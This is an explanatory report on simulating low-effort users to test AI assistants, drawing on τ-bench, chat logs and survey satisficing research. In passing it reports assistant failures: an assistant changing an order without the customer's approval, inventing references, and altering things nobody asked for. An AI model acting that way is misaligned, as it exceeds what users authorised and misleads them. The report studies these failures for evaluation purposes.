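# Simulated low-effort users in multi-turn tests of AI assistants

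## What a simulated low-effort user is and how a test with one runs

A user simulator is a program that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI system, so that researchers can test the system without recruiting people. Today the program is usually a large language model, the same kind of model that runs the chatbot being tested (the assistant under test). A low-effort user, real or simulated, has a goal but puts little effort into reaching it. Such a user writes short messages, gives partial or indirect answers, ignores some questions, and may leave before the job is done.

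Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, explain why testers would simulate users. A fixed set of questions with known answers is easy to rerun, but it leaves out the back-and-forth between user and system. Studies with live people include it, but they are expensive and nobody can repeat them exactly, because participants learn as they go. A simulated user can bring the same task to every assistant under the same conditions. Balog and Zhai define user simulation as building an agent that, given a task, a system and information about a user, can produce every action this user might take while attempting the task with the system. In a low-effort simulation, the information about the user specifies that they put in little effort.

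Researchers usually supply that information as a written description. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reuses earlier work's description of a typical user who "occasionally makes mistakes and minimizes effort". Mistakes and low effort are separate traits, but they are related, since someone who doesn't reread a message will leave the typos in.

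### The test, step by step

A person might want a phone plan for under $30 a month with 20 GB of data, roaming abroad and no contract. A phone company's assistant can look up plans and sign the person up. A test of this conversation needs a hidden goal, instructions for the simulator, a way to pass messages back and forth, a stopping rule and a scorer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) combines these parts in a form that later work has widely adopted. In its 165 tasks, a language model plays the customer of an online shop or an airline.

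The simulator gets a written goal that the assistant never sees. Yao and colleagues worded each goal so that only one final state of the company's database could satisfy it. To do this, they drafted an instruction, ran a trial conversation, looked for places where the customer could reasonably have answered in two ways, then rewrote the instruction and ran it again. The phone plan example would need an invented catalogue in which only one plan meets the customer's goal.

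| Plan | Monthly price | Data | Contract | Roaming abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $22 | 20 GB | none | no |
| Annual | $25 | 30 GB | 12 months | yes |
| Traveller | $28 | 20 GB | none | yes |
| Max | $40 | unlimited | none | yes |

Only Traveller meets this goal. The test designer must also choose how much detail the goal should contain. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which trains models specifically to play users, found that a simulator without a goal can't be directed towards a task, while one given every detail just repeats those details. The paper settled on a short summary of what the user wants. A test with a checkable outcome can leave out less, because a scorer can't fairly mark an assistant down for missing roaming if the goal doesn't mention it.

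*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, prints its simulator's prompt in full. The prompt's general rules require the model to write one message at a time, paraphrase the scenario instead of reciting it, invent nothing the scenario leaves out, and hold back specific facts until the assistant asks for them. The scenario follows these rules and describes why the customer is calling, what the customer does and doesn't know, and how to react to particular things the assistant might say. It can also include a persona, a short description of the kind of person the customer is.

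The simulator opens with a request, and the assistant either looks something up or replies. After each reply, the simulator writes the next message. It receives only the assistant's messages, not its database lookups. Yao and colleagues generate the simulator's messages with some randomness and the assistant's with as little as possible, so the same goal leads to a differently worded conversation on each run.

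In τ-bench, the conversation ends when the simulator writes a special end marker or the assistant has taken 30 actions. Barres and colleagues give their simulator three markers, for a satisfied goal, a transfer to another agent, and a scenario that has no information left to offer. None of these covers a customer who runs out of patience, which requires an extra rule. The blog post *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes one from a travel-planning test. The simulated user grades each of the assistant's actions on a five-point scale for whether it moves the plan forward, and the grades determine when the user loses patience and quits.

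Yao and colleagues compute the score as a product, r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome. The second is 1 if the assistant's messages contain every fact the customer needed, which a program checks by searching for the exact text. In the phone plan example, the account must show Traveller. If the customer's goal also includes asking for the yearly cost, the replies must contain "336".

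Because the conversations vary, a single run is weak evidence. Yao and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the chance that *all* of k separate runs succeed. If an assistant succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to pick k successes divided by the number of ways to pick any k runs. The benchmark averages this over tasks. An assistant that gets the phone plan right in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^2 of 15/28, about 54%. The best model in their 2024 tests, GPT-4o, had a pass^1 of about 61% on the shop tasks and a pass^8 under 25%.

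Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can score 1 and still have behaved badly, for example by changing an order without the customer's clear approval. More important here, this kind of scoring doesn't count the work that the assistant hands to the customer. An assistant that asks ten questions gets the same 1 as one that asks two, as long as it stays under its limit of actions.

### The same goal, two customers

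With a cooperative simulator, the phone-plan conversation is short. The customer opens with something like "Hi! I'm looking for a plan under $30 a month with 20 GB of data, no contract, and roaming for when I travel. Could you help me find one?" The assistant searches the catalogue, offers Traveller and asks for confirmation. The customer replies "Yes please, that sounds perfect, thank you!" The test ends with a pass, which shows that the assistant can filter a list.

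This is only slightly exaggerated. Barres and colleagues include a sample conversation in which a customer has no phone signal. The assistant asks for a phone number, a customer ID, or a full name with date of birth. Although the simulator's prompt includes an instruction to hold facts back, the customer supplies both the number and the name, then offers anything else the assistant might need.

The low-effort version of the test keeps the same goal, catalogue and scorer and changes only the customer, whose first message is "need a cheaper phone plan". The assistant asks about budget, data and travel in one message, and the customer replies "under 30". If the assistant then offers Basic because it is cheapest, without following up on data and travel, the customer types "ok" and leaves. The account shows Basic, and the score is 0.

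A better assistant goes back to the questions and asks them one at a time. The customer answers "same as now, 20ish" about data and "yeah sometimes" about using the phone abroad. The assistant offers Annual and mentions the twelve-month term. When the customer says "no contract", it offers Traveller instead, and the customer replies "fine". The assistant scores 1. Both assistants would have passed with the cooperative customer, so testing with that customer alone would not have shown the difference between them.

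The simulated customer who said "ok" to Basic was doing what survey researchers call satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer to save the effort of finding a better one. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) sets two standards for a simulator. It should convey everything in its goal over the course of the conversation, and it should resemble real users in phrasing and pace. The paper notes that a simulator which drops a requirement can make an assistant look like a failure when the simulator is at fault. The customer who took Basic fails the first standard but may meet the second, since people do say "ok" to the wrong plan.

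A workable compromise is to have the low-effort customer briefly give any fact the assistant asks for directly, and volunteer almost nothing. The assistant can then learn about roaming by asking, so missing it counts as the assistant's mistake. The assistant did ask about travel once, in a bundle of three questions. The designer has to decide before the test runs whether one attempt like that counts as asking.

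### From telephone systems to language models

Simulated users are older than today's chatbots. Engineers first built them for spoken dialogue systems, the telephone services that booked flights or found restaurants by voice. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, by Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, reviews the early designs. Some followed handwritten rules and always gave the same reply in the same situation. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a probabilistic design in which the simulated caller's next action depended only on the system's last action, P(a_u | a_s). Because that caller had no goal, its replies often made no sense in the wider conversation.

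Levin and colleagues then reduced the model to a few numbers. One was the probability that the caller supplies the fact the system has just requested, and another set governed how many further facts the caller adds unprompted. According to the review, these numbers implicitly fix how cooperative the caller is and how much initiative the caller takes. Lowering the first number and moving the second set towards zero produces a low-effort user, so the model could simulate one some twenty years before anyone wrote one into a prompt.

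The best-known design of that period came from the same Cambridge laboratory in 2007. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, by Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, describes a simulated caller with a goal and an agenda. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of acting on incomplete information.) The goal consists of constraints, such as a central bar that serves beer, and requests, such as the bar's phone number. The agenda is a stack of things the caller still has to say, with "goodbye" at the bottom. On each turn the simulator takes some number of items off the top, and the system's replies can add new ones.

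For the phone plan, the stack would start with four constraints. A caller with n = 4 states them all in the first message, while a caller with n = 1 needs four turns. The Cambridge group kept n mostly small, so the caller volunteered little at a time. They used the simulator to train a dialogue system, which then found a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations with 40 real people. Balog and Zhai describe the simulator as a probabilistic framework whose numbers can come from an expert's rules or from data, and they reject the label "rule-based" that writers often give it.

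The effort settings became explicit in CoSearcher, a 2021 simulator by Salle and colleagues for search assistants that ask clarifying questions. Balog and Zhai describe two settings. Cooperativeness, which ranges from 0 to 1, determines whether the simulated user answers a wrong guess with only "no" or adds a hint. Patience is the number of turns the user will tolerate.

Language models later took over the role of the simulated user. A designer could then describe a customer in a paragraph and get fluent messages in any domain, without building a stack or probability tables. Written descriptions replaced adjustable settings. For example, one τ-bench customer who wants to return a water bottle is described as "in debt and sad today, but very brief", and how brief the messages are depends on the model.

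### Why a helpful model makes an easy customer

The models that usually simulate low-effort users have been trained extensively as assistants. Developers tune them to write complete, well-organised answers, free of ambiguity and grammatical errors. As part of that tuning, human raters score single replies in isolation, and the blog post on multi-turn evaluation argues that this rewards answering at once over asking a question whose benefit would only show up later. When such a model plays the user, it keeps its assistant habits, so it states its needs in full, answers the assistant's questions and is pleasant.

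Naous and colleagues found that assistants prompted to play users simulate them poorly, and that better assistants do so less well. Real users reveal what they want bit by bit, partly because typing is work. Typing is no effort for a language model, so it has no reason to be brief unless its prompt or training supplies one. Naous and colleagues also found that their purpose-built user models matched real people's messages more closely when they started from a raw pretrained model than from one already tuned as an assistant. This fits their hypothesis that assistant tuning makes a model worse at simulating users.

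These habits can make a simulator stop acting as the user altogether. Balog and Zhai cite tests in which the simulated user started acting as the assistant partway through. Naous and colleagues cite earlier work that found prompted simulators rarely end a conversation. A simulated user who never leaves makes the test much easier for the assistant. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses τ-bench tasks, calls simulated users unreliable proxies for people in its subtitle.

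### Hostile, malicious and indecisive users

If a simulated user is too cooperative, making it difficult in every way at once lowers the assistant's scores, but nobody can interpret the result. Several kinds of difficult behavior look alike in the messages the assistant receives.

Hostility is a mood, and mood is separate from how much effort a user makes. The water-bottle customer is sad and brief, but could as easily be cheerful and brief, or furious at great length. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) treats such traits separately. It keeps the task, the goal and the success criteria fixed and varies only the user's communication style, turning each trait on or off for each persona. The starting traits are terseness, ambiguity, skepticism and frustration. Terseness and ambiguity come closest to low effort, since a skeptical or frustrated user may argue with the assistant, which takes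 energy.

Barres and colleagues' "Hard" persona mixes low effort with other traits. The persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who shares information only when asked, which is low effort, but who also finds technical terms baffling, interrupts with anxious questions and needs constant reassurance, which takes more effort. Assistants did better with the patient "Easy" persona, but the result can't show which of the librarian's traits made the difference. Surprisingly, assistants did about as badly on tasks with no persona as on the Hard ones, or worse.

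An attacker who tries to talk the phone company's assistant into a staff discount wants it to break its rules, and will often write long, careful messages to get there, so the scorer has to reward refusal. The low-effort customer wants what the assistant is there to provide, so the assistant succeeds when the customer gets it.

A change of goal is the hardest to tell apart from a late disclosure, because the user may word both the same way. If a customer sends "needs to work abroad" on the fifth turn, it might be a requirement they had all along or one they just thought of. You can only tell from the hidden goal, which is a good reason to write the goal down before the conversation starts. A fixed goal can still include alternatives. One τ²-bench customer wants to cancel an air purifier, or the whole order if that isn't possible, but wants to cancel nothing if the refund can't go to a gift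 card. The customer's request changes during the conversation while the goal stays the same. Early simulators accidentally let the goal itself change. Levin's callers could keep changing what they wanted throughout the call, and no assistant can satisfy a customer like that, however good its questions are.

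## How much effort real chatbot users put into their messages

To imitate real users, a designer needs to know how often they reply to several questions with a few words, as the invented phone-plan customer does by answering three questions with "under 30". The designer also needs to know how often users skip a question and when they give up. Researchers have studied this in conversation logs, in transcripts they labelled turn by turn, and in interviews.

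### Message length

Most messages to chatbots are short. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset that pairs real chatbot conversations with what the users were thinking, the median user message is 13 tokens, or about ten words. The median assistant reply is 561 tokens, over forty times as long. Users' messages stay about the same length throughout a conversation.

Bank customers write even less. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, examined 4,000 conversations between customers of Nubank, a digital bank, and the assistant that handles its card deliveries in Brazil. The median customer typed 19 words in total, and the median conversation had three customer messages, or roughly six words per message. In 89% of conversations, the customer typed 50 words or fewer. These customers could be brief because the assistant could look up their delivery details itself, whereas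 the phone company's assistant has no way to look up whether someone plans to travel.

People also write briefly to AI agents, assistants that run commands and edit files on a user's behalf. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,000 agent sessions, half from public datasets and half from logs of their company's internal assistant. The median message was 82 characters, or about 15 words of English, though some of the sessions were in Chinese, where 82 characters convey much more. Commands made up 63% of messages.

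### Why averages mislead

All of those figures are medians, because a few very long messages can pull the mean far above the length of a typical message. Suppose someone pastes a 1,500-word contract into a chatbot and then sends nine follow-ups of five words each, such as "what about the deposit part". The mean length of the ten messages is about 155 words, and the median is 5. A simulator tuned to the mean would write a long paragraph every turn, which this person never did, and one tuned to the median would get the follow-ups right but never paste the contract.

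Conversation length has the same problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports the figures below for WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and for chats shared by users of four other products. The figures for agent sessions are from Lv and colleagues, who counted only sessions with more than one user message.

| Conversations | Mean exchanges | Median exchanges |
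|---|---|---|
| Gemini, shared chats | 11.2 | 3 |
| ChatGPT, shared chats | 7.5 | 3 |
| Grok, shared chats | 6.2 | 3 |
| Perplexity, shared chats | 1.6 | 1 |
| WildChat | 3.3 | 2 |
| Agent sessions with several user messages | 25.8 | 10 |

Gemini's mean is nearly twice Grok's, but the median is 3 for both. A few very long chats account for the gap. A single average across all of these products would not accurately describe any of them.

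It helps to count first messages separately from follow-ups, and pasted text separately from typed text. Lv and colleagues do some of this. They found that 99.2% of real follow-ups were under 1,500 characters, so they treat a longer simulated message as a sign that the simulator has started doing the assistant's job. They first check whether the message looks like pasted code, because real users paste code too.

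### Unanswered questions and early exits

Message length doesn't show whether the user read the question, so someone has to read the conversations turn by turn to find out. Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Having Lunch Now* for a planning assistant called PITCH. PITCH ran on GPT-4 and messaged people on Slack, a workplace chat application, every morning to ask about their plans and every evening to ask how the day had gone. Twelve graduate students, nearly all in computer science, used it for 14 weekdays in October 2024, producing 336 conversations. The researchers then labelled what the students did in each turn, and three of the labels describe low effort.

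| Label | What the student did | Average share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Left a message without a reply when the conversation clearly wasn't over | 24.0% |
| Not Answered | Replied, but skipped a question or gave an irrelevant answer | 5.1% |
| Not Interested | Gave a minimal or vague reply | 2.9% |

Abbas and colleagues calculated each label's share of the turns in a conversation and then averaged those shares over all 336 conversations, so 24.0% is an average share of turns, not the proportion of conversations in which a student ignored PITCH. In 109 of the 336 conversations (32.4%), the student left the last message unanswered. Nine of the twelve students did this at least once, and ten failed at least once to answer everything PITCH asked.

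PITCH also sent the last message in every conversation. One student said "Bye" twice and got another cheerful farewell each time. The count of 109 therefore depends on the coders' judgement of which messages called for a reply.

PITCH also caused some of the skipped questions, because it often asked two things at once and replied as soon as a message arrived. When it asked one student about three planned tasks, the student answered across three messages, "Perfect", "Yes, I started all of them" and "Hopefully I will finish by this weekend". PITCH asked new questions after each message, so the student seems to be ignoring it. About 3% of turns were late answers like these, and a program that only counted unanswered questions would mistake them for inattention.

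Other replies do look like satisficing. When PITCH asked a student how they could schedule some time for themselves that week, the student replied "Make sense", which didn't answer the question.

The same person's effort could vary within a day. One student typed out a list of eight tasks after waking up and came back an hour later, unprompted, to report which were finished. When PITCH asked about the remaining tasks, apparently that same evening, the student replied "Whatever, I'm too busy to chat or do any reflection". A simulated user whose persona makes it equally terse all the time doesn't reproduce this variation.

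A departure rate of one third is probably wrong for a customer-service test. The students had volunteered to try a productivity assistant and received $50, which might have made them more patient than most people. But PITCH started the conversations and often had a goal the student didn't share, and an assistant like that is easier to ignore than one you contacted because your card hasn't arrived.

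Logs from assistants that people choose to contact also leave it unclear how much effort users put in. In the Nubank data, 24.3% of conversations contain a single customer message. Some of those customers got their answer and left happy, while others gave up, and the message count doesn't show which.

Some abandoned conversations never reach a dataset. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between coding agents and developers who had agreed to share their logs, and used a language model to rate each session's success from 0 to 100. The average was 73.2. The researchers calculate that if abandoned sessions missing from the logs made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the true average would be 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

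### Brief corrections and late details

A short message doesn't always mean a careless user. In Baumann and colleagues' data, developers using Claude Code pushed back on its work in about 46% of their prompts, with corrections, rejections or reports of failures, and interrupted it in about another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. Baumann and colleagues also had a model sort each session by type of user. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects the details. The "vague requester", who says little and leaves the decisions to the agent, was less common.

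Message length measures how much users type, which doesn't show whether they read the assistant's reply. A user has to look at a file to tell an agent that it edited the wrong one. Similarly, a phone customer who answers "no contract" when the assistant offers the Annual plan has read the offer, while one who says "ok" to the Basic plan without reading the offer types even less. A simulator that is only told to be brief could behave like either customer.

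Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65.0% of a coding agent's code when they let it write practically all the code, compared with 55.9% when they shared the work. The agent may have done better in those sessions, or the developers may have checked less, and the researchers couldn't always tell which.

Lv and colleagues found corrections in 38.7% of the agent sessions with more than one user message. This is weaker evidence, partly because a quarter of their sessions come from the SWE-chat data, and partly because they searched for words such as "wrong", "error" and "fix". The search counts "now fix the login page" as a correction, even when it is a new instruction. Lv and colleagues also report corrections in 2.0% of sessions with a single user message, which should contain none because their definition of a correction requires a later message.

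Feedback is much rarer in ordinary chat. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier dataset, WildFeedback, for which researchers found feedback in 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations (3.89%). Much of it was as vague as "wrong" or "try again". The gap between 4% and 39% partly reflects different methods, but the situations also differ. An agent session runs for many turns and produces files that have to work for the user, while a person who gets a poor answer from a chatbot can close the window.

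The logs also offer some evidence that users disclose information gradually. Lv and colleagues found that 75.9% of their sessions had more than one user message, and they conclude that users rarely give a complete specification at the start. Turn counts alone can't prove this, since later messages may bring new ideas or unrelated tasks. The PITCH transcripts show gradual disclosure more directly. One student mentioned that they were fasting only after PITCH asked which healthy snack they would take on a hike. Seven of the twelve students gave constraints or personal details like this when they turned a suggestion down. A simulator that reveals facts only when asked directly would not reproduce this behavior, since the students often disclosed a fact because the assistant had got something wrong.

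### How assistants' failures lead to shortcuts

Logs record what people typed but not why they stopped. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people for 30 minutes each to find out why. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research. The other five, who included schoolteachers, retired people and house helpers, mostly used them for things like general questions and language learning.

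After a bad answer, users usually tried the easiest fix first. Eight of the eleven experienced users described sending the request again, one of them "out of sheer laziness". Others asked for a general improvement, like a better "flow". If that failed, people started a new chat, tried another chatbot, or took the flawed answer and fixed it themselves. One participant gave up once the assistant had got basic things wrong more than twice, and another after 15 to 20 minutes. A few supplied more context when retrying didn't work. The inexperienced users often gave up because they hadn't realised they could correct a chatbot.

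Sharma and colleagues argue that the two sides make each other worse. They coded the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, four rules that cooperative speakers follow: stay relevant, say what you have evidence for, be clear, and give the right amount of information. Each kind of failure by the assistant had a counterpart on the user's side:

- The assistant drifts from the goal, even after the user restates it, so the user abandons the conversation.
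- The assistant invents references, which makes every answer expensive to check, so a user in a hurry copies the answer without checking.
- The assistant apologises, repeats the same answer and asks nothing, so a user who can't find the words for the problem gets no help in describing it.
- The assistant leaves out some requirements or changes things nobody asked it to change, and the user replies with a minimal tweak instead of a full explanation.

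Interviews with 16 people can't show how common any of this is, and people may prefer to blame the chatbot for their own haste. But in a second study, Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that effort depends on the interface as well as the person. They built a chatbot interface with six aids for giving feedback, and 20 people used both it and ordinary ChatGPT for goal-directed tasks. The participants gave more and better feedback with the aids.

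This complicates simulator design, because a persona prompt usually fixes the user's effort before the conversation starts. A simulated user closer to Sharma and colleagues' participants would start with moderate effort, retry lazily after one bad answer and leave after two or three. It would also make the test harder, since an assistant that made an early mistake would have to recover with less help from the user.

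### Whether users change, and whose logs these are

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tested whether people write better messages as they gain experience with a chatbot. They studied 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot who were probably new to it, using all 812,650 of their conversations from April to September 2024. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from one to fifty or more, and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

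Individual Copilot users' sentences became only 6–10% more complex, by the study's stand-in measure of complexity. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large and were there from the beginning, so heavy users hadn't become more elaborate writers through practice. Copilot's users as a whole did change considerably over the six months, because newcomers arrived with different habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users, whose ways of wording requests settled early and then stayed the same.

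Neither result contradicts the interviews. A person can write the same kind of opening message for months and still give up faster on a bad day, or with a bad assistant. Hicke and Tomlinson also point out that their averages would hide people who changed in opposite directions, and sentence length can't show whether anyone skipped a question.

Researchers often use the WildChat collection to study chatbot users and to train models that imitate them. WildChat's creators offered free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat users chose tasks and topics most like those of the *heaviest* Copilot users. Even among WildChat's light users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among light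 users of Copilot. WildChat also contains a lot of traffic that isn't conversation, such as large batches of translation requests built from one template, which can skew averages in any direction.

On Copilot, light users sent fewer messages per conversation than heavy users and wrote simpler sentences. WildChat represents light users worst, so a simulated low-effort user modelled on it is likely to put in more effort than many real ones. Copilot's data is also biased, because about 62% of its conversations in early April 2024 were simple factual lookups, which take few words.

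## Survey research on respondents who minimise effort, and what it offers simulator design

The logs and interviews show what low-effort users do, but they help little in predicting which questions a person will answer badly. Survey researchers have worked on that problem for decades, because bored respondents can fill in a whole questionnaire without thinking and spoil its results. Their main theory applies satisficing, an idea Herbert Simon introduced in 1956, to how people answer questions.

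### Four steps to an answer

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, divides the work of answering into four steps. He is the psychologist who set out the theory in full in 1991. If the phone company's assistant asks "How much data do you use in a typical month?", a careful customer goes through all four:

1. Comprehension: the customer works out what the question means, for example whether data used over home wifi counts.
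2. Retrieval: they search their memory for anything relevant, such as recent bills or the month they ran out.
3. Judgement: they combine what they remember into one estimate.
4. Response selection: they turn the estimate into an answer the company can use, such as "20 GB".

Krosnick calls this optimizing, and he doubts that many people keep it up for a whole questionnaire. In weak satisficing, people take all four steps but hurry through them. The customer might remember only last month's bill and type "20ish". In strong satisficing, people skip retrieval and judgement and pick an answer that looks reasonable. A person can fall anywhere between full effort and almost none.

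Weak satisficing typically leads people to take the first acceptable answer in a list or to acquiesce, which means agreeing with whatever the question asserts. People tend to look first for reasons to agree, and a tired person may stop before looking for reasons to disagree. Acquiescence can also be strong satisficing, when someone agrees only out of politeness, without considering the statement.

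Strong satisficing has four other typical forms. Respondents say "don't know", choose the option that keeps things as they are, give every item in a list the same rating, or answer at random, which Krosnick (1991) calls "mental coin-flipping".

### When people cut corners

Roberts, in *Satisficing in Surveys*, gives the 1991 formula for how likely a person is to satisfice:

p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)]

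The a terms are weights. Difficulty covers confusing wording, facts that are hard to remember, and distractions. Ability includes general thinking skills and already having a view on the topic. Motivation depends on whether the person cares about the topic, expects the answers to matter, and still has energy.

Because the formula multiplies ability and motivation, losing one does more harm when the other is already low. Suppose all the weights are 1 and a question has a difficulty of 2. For someone who scores 4 on both ability and motivation, the ratio is 2/16, or 0.125, and it rises to 0.25 if their motivation drops to 2. For someone with an ability of 2, the same drop in motivation raises the ratio from 0.25 to 0.5, twice as large an increase. These numbers are invented, and the ratio isn't a true probability because it can exceed 1. The formula is useful for the direction of each effect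 and for the claim that the effects multiply.

A persona prompt that says to minimise effort sets motivation low for the whole conversation and ignores how difficult each question is. If Krosnick is right, the same customer should easily answer "What's your budget?" but give up on "How would you rank price, coverage, data and roaming?" The customer's answers should also get worse as the number of questions grows.

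### How well the predictions hold up

Roberts and three co-authors reviewed 141 journal articles published between 1987 and 2015 that compared the quality of answers from different groups of respondents. Task difficulty had a significant effect in 74% of the articles that examined it, motivation in 68% and ability in 61%. For some shortcuts, however, the significant effects often ran in the opposite direction to the one expected.

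| Shortcut | Articles | Found an effect the theory predicts | Found an effect against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring options by their place in a list | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| "Don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Leaving a question blank | 34 | 18 | 12 |
| Identical ratings | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |

The claim that the three factors multiply has weaker support. Sixty-four articles examined more than one of the factors, and only half of those reported a significant interaction between them. This count also ignores the size of each study, and journals may have rejected studies that found no effect. The factors were also hard to identify. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only two-thirds of the time on whether it measured motivation, and Roberts settled the disagreements.

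Roberts raises the more basic problem that very few studies measure satisficing directly. Most infer it from the shortcuts it's supposed to explain. When researchers find no effect, they usually conclude that their respondents weren't satisficing, so it's hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

Survey respondents clearly say yes too often, a tendency called acquiescence, but the reason is in doubt. Krosnick reports that across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. In 1999 Krosnick thought the evidence favoured satisficing as the explanation, since acquiescence was more common among tired people and on hard questions. The later count of articles is much less favourable to that explanation, and Roberts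 suggests that personality and culture also play a part.

Acquiescence is also fairly stable in the short run. Krosnick reports that a person's tendency to agree correlates at about 0.75 with the same tendency a month later, but only at about 0.35 after four years. A designer could therefore give each simulated user their own tendency to say yes, and let "idk" depend on how hard the question is. The survey evidence supports separating the two better than it supports a single effort setting that controls everything.

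### Careless respondents

Some people stop reading the questions altogether. Survey researchers call this careless or insufficient-effort responding, and Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, treat it as the extreme end of satisficing. They cite estimates from 3% to 46% of respondents, depending on the sample and the method of detection, with 8–12% most typical. In their own study, 1,112 Turkish students filled in a paper questionnaire that included an instruction to choose "Neutral" for one item, and 126 (11.3%) chose something else. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, put the usual range at 5–15% of responses and note that far more people may be careless for part of a survey.

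Bowling and colleagues describe three ways to catch careless respondents:

- Attention checks have one obviously right answer, such as disagreeing with "I work 14 months in a year". They make the questionnaire longer, and odd items can annoy the people who commission it.
- Timing flags anyone who answers faster than two seconds per item, so a page of 20 items should take at least 40 seconds. It misses people who rush and then take a break on the same page.
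- Pattern measures look for answers that hardly vary. On a five-point scale, a person who gives 20 identical answers has a standard deviation of 0, and one who alternates between two neighbouring points has 0.51. The maximum is 2.05. These measures miss people who answer at random.

None of these methods is reliable alone. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* cites an earlier finding that some people give the "wrong" answer to an attention check even after reading it aloud. Gallup, which studied 6,178 online panel members, warns that suspicious-looking answers are sometimes genuine and that deleting too many can skew results against particular groups.

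Two of the three methods carry over easily to chat. An assistant can check a user's attention by offering something that contradicts what the user has said, and a tester can look for runs of identical replies. Timing is useful only for real users, because the time a language model takes to produce a message has nothing to do with how carefully a person would have read the question.

Researchers sometimes study careless responding by telling people to answer carelessly. Goldammer and colleagues did this in 2020 and concluded that measures of overly uniform answers don't work. Denison and Wiernik, in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, objected that the instructions caused serious problems with the experiment. Telling a language model to be lazy may have the same weakness, since the model might imitate a single stereotype, while real people are lazy in different ways. This is only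 an analogy, but it's a reason to compare prompted laziness with real users before relying on it.

### Web forms and chat surveys

Surveys run as chats are the closest link between questionnaires and chatbots. In 2019 Kim and colleagues asked people closed questions through either a web form or a chatbot, and also varied the style of language. *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface* (Celino and Re Calegari, 2020) summarises the result as a potential advantage for the chatbot, with less satisficing and better data. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues, 2025) also describes the chatbot's answers as higher in quality.

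Celino and Re Calegari got a similar result without any AI. Their tool presents a fixed set of questions in a chat window, and people answer mostly with buttons and star ratings. It was as reliable as a traditional questionnaire and produced better responses, and people preferred it. Chat may lead people to try a little harder than a form does, so web surveys could overestimate how much people satisfice in chat. The advantage might also have come from novelty, which would fade once people talk to chatbots every day.

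Respondents also seem to make more effort when an interviewer is physically present. Krosnick reports more acquiescence by telephone than face to face, perhaps because people feel less accountable on the phone. Celino and Re Calegari cite a 2008 study that found more satisficing on the web than in face-to-face interviews. A chatbot talks like a person, but no one is there to be disappointed by a lazy answer, so it's hard to guess where it falls between a web survey and a face-to-face interview.

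Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, provide the best evidence on acquiescence towards a language model. They used a chat interface to survey 1,800 people from an online panel about national issues, the economy, news and their jobs. One group got no follow-up questions. For a second group, a language model sorted each answer into a category and asked the person to confirm the category. For a third group, the model asked for more detail.

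Respondents in the second group confirmed 92–96% of the model's categories, depending on the question. Human coders who read a sample of the same answers agreed with the model only 61–91% of the time. The gap was widest for news sources, where respondents confirmed 93% of the categories and the coders agreed with 61%. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders thought it applied to 10–40% of answers.

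Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, which fits the pattern. But respondents also knew what they had meant. Someone who types "prices" knows whether they were thinking of rent or groceries, while a coder has to guess. The gap is therefore better treated as an upper limit on how often people accepted a wrong category. Accepting a wrong category also had no bad consequences for respondents, whereas someone choosing a phone plan can be harmed by accepting the wrong one.

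Asking for more detail made answers more specific and better explained, but it doubled the average chat length from three minutes to six. The evidence on who left is inconsistent. Barari and colleagues count 43 dropouts in the group without follow-ups and 88 in the group that confirmed categories. In their statistical analysis, however, the increase is among people who were asked for more detail, with 2–3% more of them leaving after the first question. They don't resolve the discrepancy, though most people stayed in either case.

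### From survey answers to chat messages

The table pairs each survey shortcut with a counterpart in chat, using the phone-plan customer as the example. Pairings marked "Analogy" have no known test with users of an AI assistant.

| In a survey | In a chat | The phone-plan customer | Evidence for the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" | "idk, whatever" | Types "idk, whatever" when asked about data, despite using about 20 GB a month | Analogy |
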